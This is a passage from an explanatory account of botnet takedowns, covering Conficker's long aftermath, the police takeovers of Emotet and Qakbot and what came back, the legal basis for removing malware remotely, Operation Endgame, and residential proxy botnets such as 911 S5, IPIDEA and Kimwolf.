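A week later the operators bypassed the blocked domain names by using the peer-to-peer channel to send version C machines a new version, E, which installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people paid between $50 and $100 for the fake antivirus software. Version E deleted itself on 3 May, leaving version C in place. The operators seem to have briefly rented the botnet to another gang.

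It was also the last thing the operators are known to have done with Conficker. About a year later, a researcher quoted in eWeek's *Conficker* said the operators had done nothing for twelve months. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake antivirus business, which had taken in $72 million.

Their silence was probably at least partly a choice, because the peer-to-peer channel had worked in April. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises an explanation by the journalist Mark Bowden, who drew on a 2015 article in a restricted U.S. government journal. Bowden wrote that most experts now believed Ukrainian criminals had built Conficker as a platform for theft, but did not dare use it because it had grown so large and attracted so much attention. Consistent with this, version A checked for a Ukrainian keyboard before it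 ran, apparently so that its creators would not break the law at home. Bowden's explanation remains an inference, because the creators have not explained themselves.

### What happened to the infected machines

The Working Group considered its biggest failure to be the machines it did not clean. At the end of 2009, versions A and B were still contacting the sinkholes from about 6 million internet addresses. That number had levelled off, but many machines were still joining and leaving the botnet. In May the security company Symantec had estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some that had been infected before.

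Version C did much worse, falling from over a million addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, halving roughly every five months. The Rendon Group lists several ways for version C to update itself but none for it to infect new machines. It was also harder to remove than A or B, since it disabled the Windows safe mode and searched every second for security programs to shut down. Version C shrank despite these stronger defences because it had stopped infecting new machines, while A and B kept their numbers. These are counts of addresses, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large.

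Asghari and colleagues followed the infected machines for much longer, using the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. The operators had gone and the patch was available throughout, so changes in the number of infected machines mostly reflected what owners and internet providers did. This makes Conficker unusually good for measuring clean-up, because with most botnets it is hard to separate the effects of the defenders' work from those of the operators' efforts to find new victims.

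The researchers compared 62 countries. As with Torpig, counting addresses over a week would have exaggerated Germany's infections, so they used the average number of different addresses per hour. This average misses machines that are switched off, but it allows a fair comparison of how fast the numbers changed. They left out India, where many customers shared addresses, and Malaysia, where the data had long gaps. They divided each count by the country's number of broadband subscribers.

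They then fitted a curve to each country, with growth that slowed as the worm ran out of vulnerable machines, followed by a decline of a constant percentage each week. After the peak the number of bots was

bots(*t*) = *H*e^(−γ(*t* − *t*ₚ))

where *H* is the height of the peak, *t*ₚ the week in which it occurred and γ the rate of decline. The curves fitted closely, explaining at least 95 per cent of the variation in every country.

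Infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the Working Group began blocking names. Conficker kept spreading throughout that time, though nobody was controlling it. The median rate of decline afterwards was 0.009 a week, or 37 per cent a year, so infections in the typical country took about a year and a half to halve. They fell by about 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 per cent in the fastest. These are net rates, because some machines were still being infected while others were losing the infection.

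### Whether national clean-up programmes helped

Defenders send sinkhole data to internet providers and national response teams, who warn the owners of infected machines. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Media Coverage* describes this process for the Sality operation of August 2026. By 2011 several countries, including Germany, Japan, Australia and the Netherlands, had set up programmes to pass on such warnings and help people clean their computers. Germany's programme had a call centre and a website with free removal tools.

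Conficker did not disappear significantly faster in the countries with these programmes (p = 0.54), although Asghari and colleagues had expected it to. The programmes also had no visible effect on its growth or peak.

In most of these countries, the large majority of infections were on ordinary consumer connections rather than in company networks that the programmes did not cover. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes told the researchers that they had sent the Conficker data to internet providers. The providers may have ignored it because Conficker no longer seemed dangerous.

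This is good evidence against a large effect, but the test compared only a handful of programme countries with the rest, so it could easily have missed a small one. Much of Germany's work on Conficker took place before its centre opened in 2010. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that they had warned customers themselves. Some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected, but both providers had relatively low infection peaks. Finland, which had been notifying owners since 2005, also had consistently low infection rates. A programme that starts early and providers take seriously may work better than the average result suggests.

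A country's level of technological development and its rate of software piracy explained much more. Together they accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the peaks, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Among countries with similar development, those with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. People with pirated copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates for fear that an update would disable their copy. The researchers concluded that automatic updates and removal tools that need no action from the owner were among the strongest defences available. This fits the model well, since these defences reduce recruitment and raise the rate of loss every day.

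Even the replacement of old computers reduced Conficker infections less than one might expect. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected, so owners of infected machines seem to have been slower than average to replace them.

### The latest counts

Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker when Asghari and colleagues finished their study. Around the same time, almost seven years after the worm appeared, DomainTools reported that more than 700,000 infected addresses were routinely contacting the sinkholes. The most recent worldwide estimate appears to be Bekker's, from July 2019, of as many as 500,000 machines. In the first quarter of that year, Conficker was still the third most common botnet in Hong Kong, with 565 addresses, according to HKCERT, the territory's computer emergency team.

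CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reported a much higher figure, more than 2.5 million infections in 2017. That number is the security company Trend Micro's total detections for the year, which can count the same machine many times, but it does show that the worm was still trying to spread.

If the number of infected machines had fallen by 37 per cent a year from a million in late 2014, only about 110,000 would have been left by mid-2019. Either the estimate of 500,000 was too high or the decline had slowed. It could well have slowed, because the owners most likely to clean or replace their machines would have done so first. Asghari and colleagues suggested that some of the remaining infections might be on forgotten equipment that nobody uses as a computer.

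### Who could use the infected machines

The Conficker infection is close to impossible to eradicate, and people often cite it as proof that a botnet is practically impossible to destroy. But defenders could disrupt control of it, because versions A and B looked for orders at domain names that defenders had registered or blocked. Piscitello explains that the bots also checked signatures, which kept out rival gangs as well as defenders. For most of its life, Conficker was therefore a botnet of millions of machines that nobody used.

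The operators could still have come back. On version C machines, the peer-to-peer channel was still open to anyone who had the operators' private key. For the older versions, the defence depended on registries blocking domain names every day, and the Working Group believed the operators could regain control if this stopped. By 2010 some national registries had said they would no longer block version C's names. Microsoft called the fight a partial win for the criminals, because the machines would be a threat as long as someone might still control them remotely. Some members of the Working Group also worried that a government or a skilled group could hijack the botnet, though they thought this would take considerable effort.

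Conficker's own operators got nothing from the infected machines after 2009, but other criminals could use them without Conficker's command channel. A computer that had kept Conficker for years was probably missing patches and had its security software turned off, so it was easy to infect with something else. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's sinkhole logs with those of GameOver Zeus for six weeks at the end of 2014. About 284,000 of the 1.9 million addresses with GameOver Zeus, or 15 per cent, also had Conficker. Shared and changing addresses may inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6 per cent. The researchers had expected far less overlap, because each botnet had infected only a small share of broadband customers.

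## Emotet and Qakbot: two takedowns and what came back

Emotet and Qakbot began as malware for stealing from bank accounts and later infected computers on behalf of other gangs. Police took over Emotet in January 2021 and Qakbot in August 2023. Each time, they went further than the Conficker Working Group had by making the infected computers remove the malware. Both names were back in use within a year, though neither botnet returned in quite its old form.

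### The loader business

A loader is malware used mainly to install other criminals' malware for a fee. Its operators specialise in infecting large numbers of computers, usually by email. Their best customers are ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) described Emotet as a door opener for other criminals, including the groups behind TrickBot and the Ryuk ransomware.

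An FBI affidavit published by the Justice Department (2023) shows how Qakbot's operators got paid. In August 2021 a company attacked with Conti ransomware paid a ransom of about $100,000. The next month a Qakbot administrator gave a Bitcoin address for the operators' share, and about $48,000 arrived the same day. Records on one administrator's computer linked such payments to ransoms totalling about $58 million between October 2021 and April 2023.

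For this business, one computer in the right company can be worth more than thousands in private homes. Another victim was infected with Qakbot in February 2023 and hit by ransomware the same month. It paid about $3 million and reported losses of more than $10 million. Companies normally clean their networks after such an attack, so the operators need a steady supply of new infections more than a large stock of old ones. The equipment that sends the spam may therefore be more valuable to them than the bots.

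Emotet's spam was unusually convincing because its operators disguised it as replies to real emails, which the malware had stolen from victims' email programs. The attachment was typically a Word document with instructions to enable macros, which are small programs inside Office files. Once enabled, the macros installed Emotet.

### The takeover of Emotet

Emotet's operators ran their servers in three tiers. According to an FBI affidavit in the Justice Department's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), the first tier was mostly hacked web servers whose owners seemed unaware of the hack. These servers forwarded traffic to two other tiers, which the operators rented. Each bot carried a list of dozens of first-tier addresses and tried them in turn about every fifteen minutes.

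Police outside the United States got into some of the rented servers. On 27 January 2021 Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, announced that authorities in eight countries had taken control of Emotet's several hundred servers. *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) reports that Ukrainian police arrested two people who had set up and managed the servers.

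The police reached the bots through Emotet's update system. They replaced the malware on a captured server with a file they had written, and the bots downloaded it as a routine update. The file changed the encryption keys and swapped the operators' list of servers for a list of police sinkholes. It also made Emotet uninstall itself on 25 April 2021, but did not remove ransomware or anything else that Emotet had already installed.

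The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* put the number of infected computers at 1.6 million, including more than 45,000 in the United States. Investigators had identified these computers by IP address over more than nine months, so the total is probably too high because of the overcounting described earlier. The botnet had about 40,000 active bots on an average day in 2019, according to *Emotet Redux* (2022) by Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the telecommunications company Lumen.

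By 19 February only about 2,000 American computers had received the police file, less than 5 per cent of the 45,000. A computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to get it. Some of the rest had probably been cleaned already, and others may have been the same machines counted again under old addresses. An infected machine that never received the file presumably kept its copy of Emotet after the April clean-up, although The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) described the clean-up as removing Emotet from every infected computer.

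The leftover copies were of little use to the operators, who had no other way to reach the bots once they lost their servers. *Good Europol Hunting*, by the security company Arete, notes that Emotet had no fallback channel, whereas TrickBot had one when Microsoft attacked its servers in 2020. Arete expected the disruption to last at least five or six weeks, and it lasted more than nine months.

### The second Emotet

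In mid-November 2021 the researcher Luca Ebach noticed that TrickBot was installing a new version of Emotet on computers it had already infected. Thirteen months earlier, Emotet had been installing TrickBot in the same way. Boyarchuk and colleagues report that many observers believe members of the Conti ransomware gang pushed for Emotet's revival.

By 15 November the new Emotet was sending spam. Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, found that the emails were fake replies to real conversations, presumably stolen from earlier victims. When he infected a test computer, Emotet's traffic looked much as it had before the takedown, except that the bot now contacted its servers over an encrypted web connection. The gang had evidently kept its code, stolen emails and criminal associates.

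The bots took longer to replace. Black Lotus Labs saw command servers return in November, but few bots until the middle of January 2022, almost a year after the takedown. By early March it had counted about 130,000 different bots in 179 countries, about 8 per cent of the 1.6 million counted before the takedown, although the earlier count covered more than twice as long a period. Fewer bots were active each day than in 2019. Black Lotus Labs also found only about 200 command servers in the first four months of the revival, compared with more than 300 in a single month of 2019.

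The second Emotet was also built differently. In 2019 up to 80 per cent of the command servers that Black Lotus Labs reported were infected computers that the operators used to relay traffic for other bots. The lab found no such relays in the new version. The old Emotet used one key both to encrypt messages and to check that they were genuine, while the new one handled the checking separately. The new version also collected details of each computer's hardware and running programs, which helped the operators tell real victims from researchers. These changes suggest that the operators were trying to prevent another infiltration.

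The new botnet was large enough to do real damage. Boyarchuk and colleagues, mostly at the software company VMware, recorded nine waves of attacks on VMware's customers in the first half of 2022. *Emotet Botnet Rises Again*, by the security ratings company Bitsight, reports that the company saw Emotet send spam to more than 3 million email addresses from March that year. The malware Emotet delivered included Qakbot.

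Emotet then faded, largely because of a change to Microsoft Office rather than police action. At the end of July 2022 Microsoft finished blocking macros by default in Office documents that came from the internet. Emotet infections then dropped sharply, according to WeLiveSecurity's *What's up with Emotet* (2023), published by the security company ESET. The operators tried other file types but found nothing as effective. In March 2023 they ran three small campaigns, two of which still relied on Word macros, and from the beginning of April the botnet was inactive. ESET could not tell whether they were taking a break, had run out of ideas or had sold the botnet, as was rumoured.

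These results are close to what the model in the previous section predicts. The botnet grew back after the police removed its bots, since the gang could still recruit new ones. It shrank when Microsoft cut off most of that recruitment, even though Microsoft left the existing bots alone. Microsoft's change also worked on every updated copy of Office without anyone having to find the gang.

In terms of the four ways to survive, the takedown completely ended the operators' control and got rid of many of the infections. The service stopped, but its customers could use other loaders, such as BazarLoader and IcedID, while Emotet was down. The people behind Emotet mostly survived the takedown, and in June 2024 police were still appealing for information about the alleged mastermind, known as Odd, and asking what his "current product" was, according to The Hacker News' *Emotet*.

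### The takeover of Qakbot

Qakbot also had three tiers of servers, but its first tier was made up of infected computers. The operators turned some bots into relays by installing an extra component called a supernode module. Each of the remaining bots had the addresses of 10 to 20 relays and tried to contact them every one to four minutes. The second and third tiers were rented servers outside the United States.

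The FBI got into much of this system, including computers that the administrators used, and obtained the encryption keys. This is the situation described earlier in which police can issue commands that the bots will accept. According to the Justice Department's affidavit, the FBI planned to take over the botnet in four steps:

1. Identify the infected computers that were currently serving as relays.
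2. Order each relay to replace its supernode module with one written by the FBI. The new module had a different encryption key, which locked the administrators out.
3. Order the relays to send all traffic to an FBI server and not to the second tier.
4. When the ordinary bots checked in, tell them to download an uninstaller that would disconnect them from Qakbot.

A judge approved the warrant on 21 August 2023, and the operation began four days later. Because the bots checked in so often, the FBI could reach any switched-on computer within minutes, which helped with the cleanup. The same short interval had let Qakbot's customers act quickly after buying access.

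On 29 August the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announced that the FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States, and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The 700,000 figure came from records of past infections, though some news reports took it as the number of computers the FBI had cleaned. The affidavit gives the period as September 2022 to June 2023, while Shadowserver's *News & Insights* describes a database of more than 700,000 infections going back to July 2019. Many of those computers must have been cleaned or replaced long before the takedown.

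As with Emotet, the uninstaller removed only the loader, so ransomware or a password stealer that Qakbot had installed could remain on the computer. Shadowserver's *Qakbot Botnet Disruption* (2023) therefore urged anyone who received a warning to look for other infections.

### What Qakbot's operators did next

The operation does not seem to have stopped the people behind Qakbot even for a week. Since early August they had been sending phishing emails that installed the Ransom Knight ransomware and a tool for controlling the victim's computer, and the campaign continued after the takedown. Talos, Cisco's security research group, linked it to Qakbot's affiliates through hidden data in the attached files, which identified a computer they had used before. Talos had moderate confidence that the people behind Qakbot were still active and running this campaign. It believed the FBI had hit their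 command servers but not their system for sending spam.

Other loaders partly replaced Qakbot in the market. Trend Micro's *A Look Into Pikabot Spam Wave Campaign* reported that phishing emails carrying Pikabot, a loader that closely resembled Qakbot, increased in the last quarter of 2023. It described Pikabot as a possible replacement for Qakbot and another loader, DarkGate, as a temporary one.

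Qakbot itself reappeared on 11 December 2023, 104 days after the announcement. The Hacker News' *QakBot Malware* (2023) reports that Microsoft found a small campaign targeting the hospitality industry with emails made to look as if they came from the American tax authority. The operators had created the malware the same day, so they could still produce new versions.

They do not seem to have rebuilt the botnet to anything like its former importance. In May 2025 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Rustam Gallyamov, a 48-year-old from Moscow whom they accuse of developing Qakbot from 2008 onwards and leading the group. According to the Justice Department's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*, he and his partners turned to other methods after the takedown, including "spam bomb" attacks in which they allegedly tricked employees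 into giving them access to company systems. The most recent attack it mentions took place in January 2025. The group allegedly continued to deploy the Black Basta and Cactus ransomware.

If the allegations are true, the group stayed in the same business after losing its botnet. It had sold access to companies' networks, and it could get that access without the botnet by deceiving employees directly. That probably takes more work per victim, since someone has to talk to the employee, whereas Qakbot sent its emails automatically. But the extra work is worthwhile for a gang that takes a share of ransoms in the millions.

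Gallyamov faces up to 25 years in prison, but prosecutors believe he is in Russia, and he was not in custody when they announced the charges, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted*. They also asked a court to let the government keep more than $24 million in cryptocurrency seized from him. Most of this was taken in 2023, in a seizure that included more than 170 bitcoin. A second seizure in April 2025 added only about 30 bitcoin and $700,000 in another currency. The total is nearly three times the value of the 2023 seizure, and the rest of the increase must have come from the rising price of bitcoin.

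The people behind Qakbot survived the takedown at least as well as those behind Emotet, but their botnet did worse. The operators lost control of it in a few days, the FBI removed many of the infections, and the version that returned was small. Ransomware gangs still got help breaking into companies, partly through rival loaders and partly from the people behind Qakbot, who used other methods.

### The legal basis for removing malware remotely

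The owners of the infected computers had not agreed to these operations. In the United States, the FBI relied on search warrants under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Until 2016, judges could normally issue warrants only for property in their own district, which was impractical for a botnet. An amendment that year, which CyberScoop said followed three years of deliberation and public comment, allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of computers across the country.

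The amended rule sets three conditions for botnet cases. The investigation must be into computer damage under the main American hacking law, the computers must be "protected computers" that someone has damaged without permission, and they must be in at least five judicial districts. These conditions are easy to meet. The FBI treats any computer connected to the internet as protected, and the law defines damage as any impairment of a system or its data, which covers most malware infections. Any large botnet will have bots in at least five districts.

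The warrants authorised the FBI to search the infected computers and copy evidence, such as encryption keys, lists of servers and IP addresses. The affidavits included removing the malware in the procedure and ruled out reading the owners' files or communications. In the Emotet case, foreign police had replaced the file on a server abroad, and the FBI sought a warrant only "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that it was working with the foreign police. Neither warrant covered computers outside the United States, although those received the same files.

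Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely Install Software* objected that the Qakbot warrant seemed to let the FBI enter any computer it could reach before knowing whether it was infected. The affidavit largely answers this objection, because only computers with Qakbot had the keys and addresses needed to contact the servers. Techdirt also complained that owners would never learn what the FBI had done and so could not check its work. The FBI had asked to delay notice until thirty days after the operation, and it shared data with organisations that warn victims. The complaint still has some merit, because such warnings often fail to reach the owner.

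In *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (2024), Timothy Edgar, a former White House privacy official, supports removing malware remotely but thinks a search warrant is the wrong instrument. These warrants target victims rather than suspects, and their real purpose is to repair computers. A single magistrate, who hears only the government's side, decides whether there is probable cause, not whether the software is safe to install on hundreds of thousands of machines. Edgar also worries that if a warrant can authorise deleting malware across the country because it is a tool of crime, the same reasoning could extend to file-sharing programs or, if Congress outlawed it, encryption software.

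Edgar proposes a specific law that would limit such operations to hijacked devices, forbid copying anything else, let courts seek independent technical advice and require a report afterwards. The lawyer Joel Schwarz takes a harder line in *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice*, where he questions the legal basis of an earlier operation. In 2021, the FBI removed malicious code from hundreds of private email servers without asking or alerting their owners.

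The main argument for remote removal is that asking owners to clean their own machines leaves too many infected. In 2011 the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of computers in a botnet called Coreflood, and the number infected in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. Edgar takes the remaining machines as evidence of the limits of voluntary action, although a fall of almost nine-tenths is far better than the national programmes achieved against Conficker. Remote removal is clearly faster, which matters for a loader because its operators may sell access to a machine at any time, so a delay of weeks can lead to ransomware attacks. It would be hard to justify for a botnet that defenders had already cut off permanently.

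### Operation Endgame

Since 2024 police have repeatedly tried to attack several loaders at once. Operation Endgame is a joint campaign by European and North American authorities against the malware that gives ransomware gangs their first access. It began in 2022, according to RCMP (2025). Its first public round, on 30 May 2024, targeted IcedID, SmokeLoader, SystemBC, Pikabot and Bumblebee, according to Spamhaus' *Botnets disrupted worldwide...Operation Endgame is BACK!* (2025). IcedID and Pikabot were among the loaders that had replaced Emotet and Qakbot.

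The second round targeted successors to the malware from the first, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). The targets included Qakbot and, for the second time, Bumblebee. Figures for the later rounds come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*, Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), Baba Aissa's *Opération Endgame* (2026), and Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

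| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, DanaBot, HijackLoader, TrickBot, WarmCookie | More than 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants; €3.5 million seized |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | More than 1,025 | 20 | 11 searches; one arrest, in Greece |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 | €41 million in cryptocurrency frozen |
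| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 | 681 hacked websites cleaned |

The number of servers is a poor measure of success, because operators can rent more. Gootloader accounted for only 14 of the 235 servers in the latest round, but the U.S. Department of Justice linked it to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims and losses of about $28.8 million since 2018. Its operators spread it through fake legal documents on hacked websites, so cleaning 681 of those sites at least interfered with new infections.

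The police now keep pursuing gangs that return, as they did with the users of StealC, which steals passwords and can also install other malware. After the June round, these users kept setting up new servers. The Dutch police watched for them continuously and, with their partners, had taken down 102 by November, 80 of them in Dutch operations, according to Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). Microsoft pursued TrickBot's replacement servers in a similar way in 2020, but for weeks rather than months.

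Endgame has also done more to pursue suspects and their money. By May 2025 it had seized €21.2 million in cryptocurrency, and German authorities were adding 18 suspects to the EU's most-wanted list, but there have been far fewer arrests than warrants.

### How long the disruption lasts

One reading of these cases is that takedowns fail because the gangs come back. Dark Reading's *Takedowns Prove Temporary Tactic in Cybercrime Fight* cited Emotet's return after ten months and TrickBot's recovery within weeks. Scott Scheferman, a strategist at the security company Eclypsium, told Dark Reading that such gangs have a lot of money and adapt easily. Emotet, Qakbot, DanaBot, Bumblebee and StealC all support this reading, as does the fact that ransomware gangs changed suppliers easily.

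The other reading is that takedowns succeed by draining criminals' resources and delaying their return. ITPro's *History tells us ALPHV will likely recover from recent takedown* quoted an expert who argued that rebuilding diverts money and effort from crime, citing Qakbot's months of work. The two cases give a rough idea of the delay. Qakbot took more than three months to return with a small campaign, and Emotet took almost a year to regain a sizeable botnet. The second Emotet then had only about six months of heavy activity before Microsoft's change to macros. Without the takedown, the gang would also have had all of 2021, with a larger botnet.

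The effect on crime as a whole is harder to measure. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) studied three malware delivery operations that defenders had attacked in 2015 and 2016. It called the success of takedowns mixed and noted that little was understood about how such operations respond. The security company Recorded Future examined the Emotet and Qakbot takedowns and a third operation, and found a real but limited effect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Takedowns Show Progress, But Fight Against Cybercrime Not Over* (2024).

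Better measurements exist for a neighbouring trade, websites that flood a target with traffic for a fee. *Assessing the Aftermath* followed two waves of police seizures that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second came back within about two days. But the returning sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, while the second had little effect.

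Loaders probably recover more of their business than these websites did. An attack-for-hire site depends on casual customers who have to find its new address, while a loader serves a few gangs that know its operators personally. Those connections can help a loader recover, as when TrickBot helped rebuild Emotet. A takedown still gives defenders useful time, especially if they use it to close the route the gang uses to recruit machines, but nobody did that for Emotet until eighteen months after the police seized its servers.

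## 911 S5 and the trade in hijacked home internet connections

Ransomware gangs found other loaders soon after they lost Emotet and Qakbot. Customers of residential proxies can change suppliers even more easily, since one household connection serves them about as well as another and they don't need to know the people selling it. Police and technology companies have acted against several of the largest sellers since 2024, which has produced some evidence of what happens to hijacked devices when the business renting them out closes.

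### How a residential proxy works

Suppose a customer in Europe wants to look like a resident of Texas. Their software sends a request to one of the proxy seller's servers and specifies a Texan IP address. The server picks a switched-on device in Texas, called an exit node, and passes the request to it. Home routers normally block incoming connections, but the request gets through because the device has already opened a connection to the seller from inside the home. The device then contacts the website, which logs the household's IP address, and the reply returns to the customer by the same route.

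The exit nodes of a residential proxy network can be in almost every country, but all the requests pass through servers that the seller controls. IPIDEA, a large Chinese seller, had about 7,400 servers in the second tier of its system, according to The Hacker News (2026). The network therefore relies on central servers, like the botnets with command servers described earlier.

A household address is valuable because anyone can look up which company an internet address belongs to. If it belongs to a hosting company, the visitor is probably an automated program, and many websites block it or ask for extra proof. If it belongs to a consumer internet provider, blocking it could turn away real customers, including whoever gets the address next. A proxy customer can also send each request from a different home, so no single address sends enough traffic to stand out. *Inside Residential IP Proxies*,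 by Chiapponi, Dacier and Thonnard, describes how customers use these networks to avoid detection while scraping websites (copying their contents automatically).

The connection's location also matters. A bank may become suspicious if someone uses a card from Ohio on a connection from another continent, but a proxy customer can rent an internet address in Ohio. Some uses of proxies are lawful. Companies use them to test their products in different regions, according to Globes' *Alarum Technologies slumps following FBI probe* (2026). Krebs lists unwanted uses that include advertising fraud, account takeovers and mass scraping of content for AI projects.

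Sellers get exit nodes in three main ways. Some devices come with the proxy software already installed. Some people install an app without knowing it contains the software, and others install it deliberately because the seller offers to pay for their spare bandwidth. The software usually comes as a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code that a manufacturer or app developer can add to a product.

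### How 911 S5 worked

911 S5 relied mostly on Windows users who did not know that a program they had installed also turned their computer into a proxy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, a Chinese national named YunHe Wang and others spread its malware from 2014 to July 2022. They did this partly through free virtual private networks (VPNs), programs that hide a user's internet address, such as MaskVPN and DewVPN. Wang also allegedly paid other distributors to bundle the malware with pirated software.

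Of the botnet's more than 19 million addresses, 613,841 were in the United States. Prosecutors describe the number of computers only as "millions".

Wang allegedly received about $99 million from selling access between 2018 and July 2022, which is a little over $20 million a year and only about $5 for each of the 19 million addresses. His customers made far more. The U.S. government estimates that 560,000 fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits came from 911 S5 addresses during the pandemic, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion, about 60 times Wang's alleged revenue. Only about 3 per cent of the addresses were American, but most of this fraud probably went through them, because a claim for American benefits looks most normal when it comes from an American home.

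At such low prices, a criminal has little reason to build a botnet just to hide behind it.

A home IP address does not get past every check, however. The investigation began with criminals in Ghana and the United States who used 911 S5 to place orders with stolen credit cards at an online shop for American military personnel. They submitted about 2,525 orders worth $5.5 million, but fraud detection systems and investigators stopped most of them, and the loss was about $254,000.

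Wang allegedly ran 911 S5 from about 150 rented servers, about 76 of them from American companies. The servers controlled the infected computers, ran the sales service and connected customers to the addresses they had paid for. Although the millions of infected computers were spread across nearly 200 countries, an American court order could reach roughly half of the servers that managed them.

### The seizure and the case against Wang

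911 S5 closed in July 2022, and Wang later began to rebuild it under the name CloudRouter. In May 2024 authorities in the United States, Singapore, Thailand and Germany acted against both services, seizing 23 domains and more than 70 servers. The Justice Department said this had ended the relaunch and closed the existing back doors into victims' computers. The authorities also seized assets worth about $30 million and identified another $30 million in property that they could try to confiscate. On 28 May the U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions on Wang, two associates, Jingping Liu and Yanni Zheng, and three companies that Wang owned or controlled.

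The operation provides little evidence about whether a takedown reduces the supply of proxies, because 911 S5 had stopped selling them almost two years earlier. Its customers would have had plenty of time to find other suppliers. The operation's main achievement was to stop the successor and catch the man accused of running both services.

Wang, then 35, had bought citizenship in St Kitts and Nevis. Prosecutors sought to confiscate 21 homes and investment properties in five countries, including Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore's police arrested him on 24 May 2024, which shows that an operator can be caught even when the machines he controls are spread around the world.

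Wang has still not stood trial. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Wang Yunhe v Attorney-General* (2026), a federal court in Texas indicted him on 10 May 2023, and Singapore received the American extradition request in February 2024. He has been in custody since his arrest, waiting for the hearing that will decide whether Singapore can send him to the United States. In February 2025 he challenged the seizure of 12 of the 50 items that police had taken from him, including phones, flash drives and bank cards. The Court of Appeal dismissed the last stage of that challenge on 9 July 2026 and published its reasons on 4 August.

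That ruling concerned his belongings, not his guilt or his extradition. *Cybercrime suspect fails in appeal to challenge police's seizure of his belongings* (Lum, 2026) reports that Wang has repeatedly objected to extradition. The charges carry a maximum of 65 years in prison. This account of 911 S5 is the prosecution's, and no court has yet tested it.

### BadBox 2.0 and IPIDEA

By 2025 much of the trade had moved from Windows computers to cheap Android devices, especially television boxes. These boxes are always plugged in, and their owners seldom check what software they run.

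BadBox 2.0 was a botnet of more than 10 million such devices, all running versions of Android that Google had not certified. According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), some devices already had the malware when they were sold, some downloaded it from a command server when their owners first switched them on, and others got it from an app in an unofficial store. Owners could have avoided only the last of these by being careful about apps. In July 2025 Google sued 25 unnamed people or organisations in China, accusing them of running the botnet.

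According to SC Media, Google found that software kits from IPIDEA, a proxy business with many criminal customers, had played a "key role" in adding devices to BadBox 2.0. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that more than 550 threat groups tracked by Google used IPIDEA's exit nodes in one week of January 2026, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. On 28 January, Google and its partners took action against IPIDEA's domains and cut millions of devices off from its network.

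### How Kimwolf spread through the proxies

IPIDEA's exit nodes had also become a way into people's home networks. A proxy forwards whatever requests a customer sends, so if the seller doesn't restrict where they can go, a customer can use the exit node to contact other devices on the same home network. The router's protection against outsiders doesn't prevent this, because the exit node is already inside the network.

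Criminals used this weakness to build Kimwolf, a botnet for flooding targets with traffic. They used IPIDEA's proxy connections to enter the home networks of television box owners and infect other Android devices there. Kimwolf infected millions of boxes almost overnight and became the largest botnet of its kind. Its operators had therefore recruited most of its devices by renting access to another botnet, possibly for little more than the price of an ordinary proxy subscription.

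The security company Synthient published its findings in January 2026, and dozens of proxy providers then patched their networks. Krebs reports that this helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces, whose attacks network operators could handle far more easily. In the earlier model, the patches reduced recruitment, and the providers could make them without visiting the homes with infected boxes. The total number of infected boxes may not have fallen, but each piece can send less traffic at a target.

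The fix was also incomplete. Benjamin Brundage, Synthient's founder, said in July that resellers of the large proxy networks had responded much more slowly than the networks themselves, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026).

### NetNut and the Popa botnet

After the action against IPIDEA, many customers moved to NetNut, a proxy service owned by the Israeli company Alarum Technologies, which is listed on Nasdaq. Brundage said NetNut matched IPIDEA in size, daily traffic, quality and price per gigabyte.

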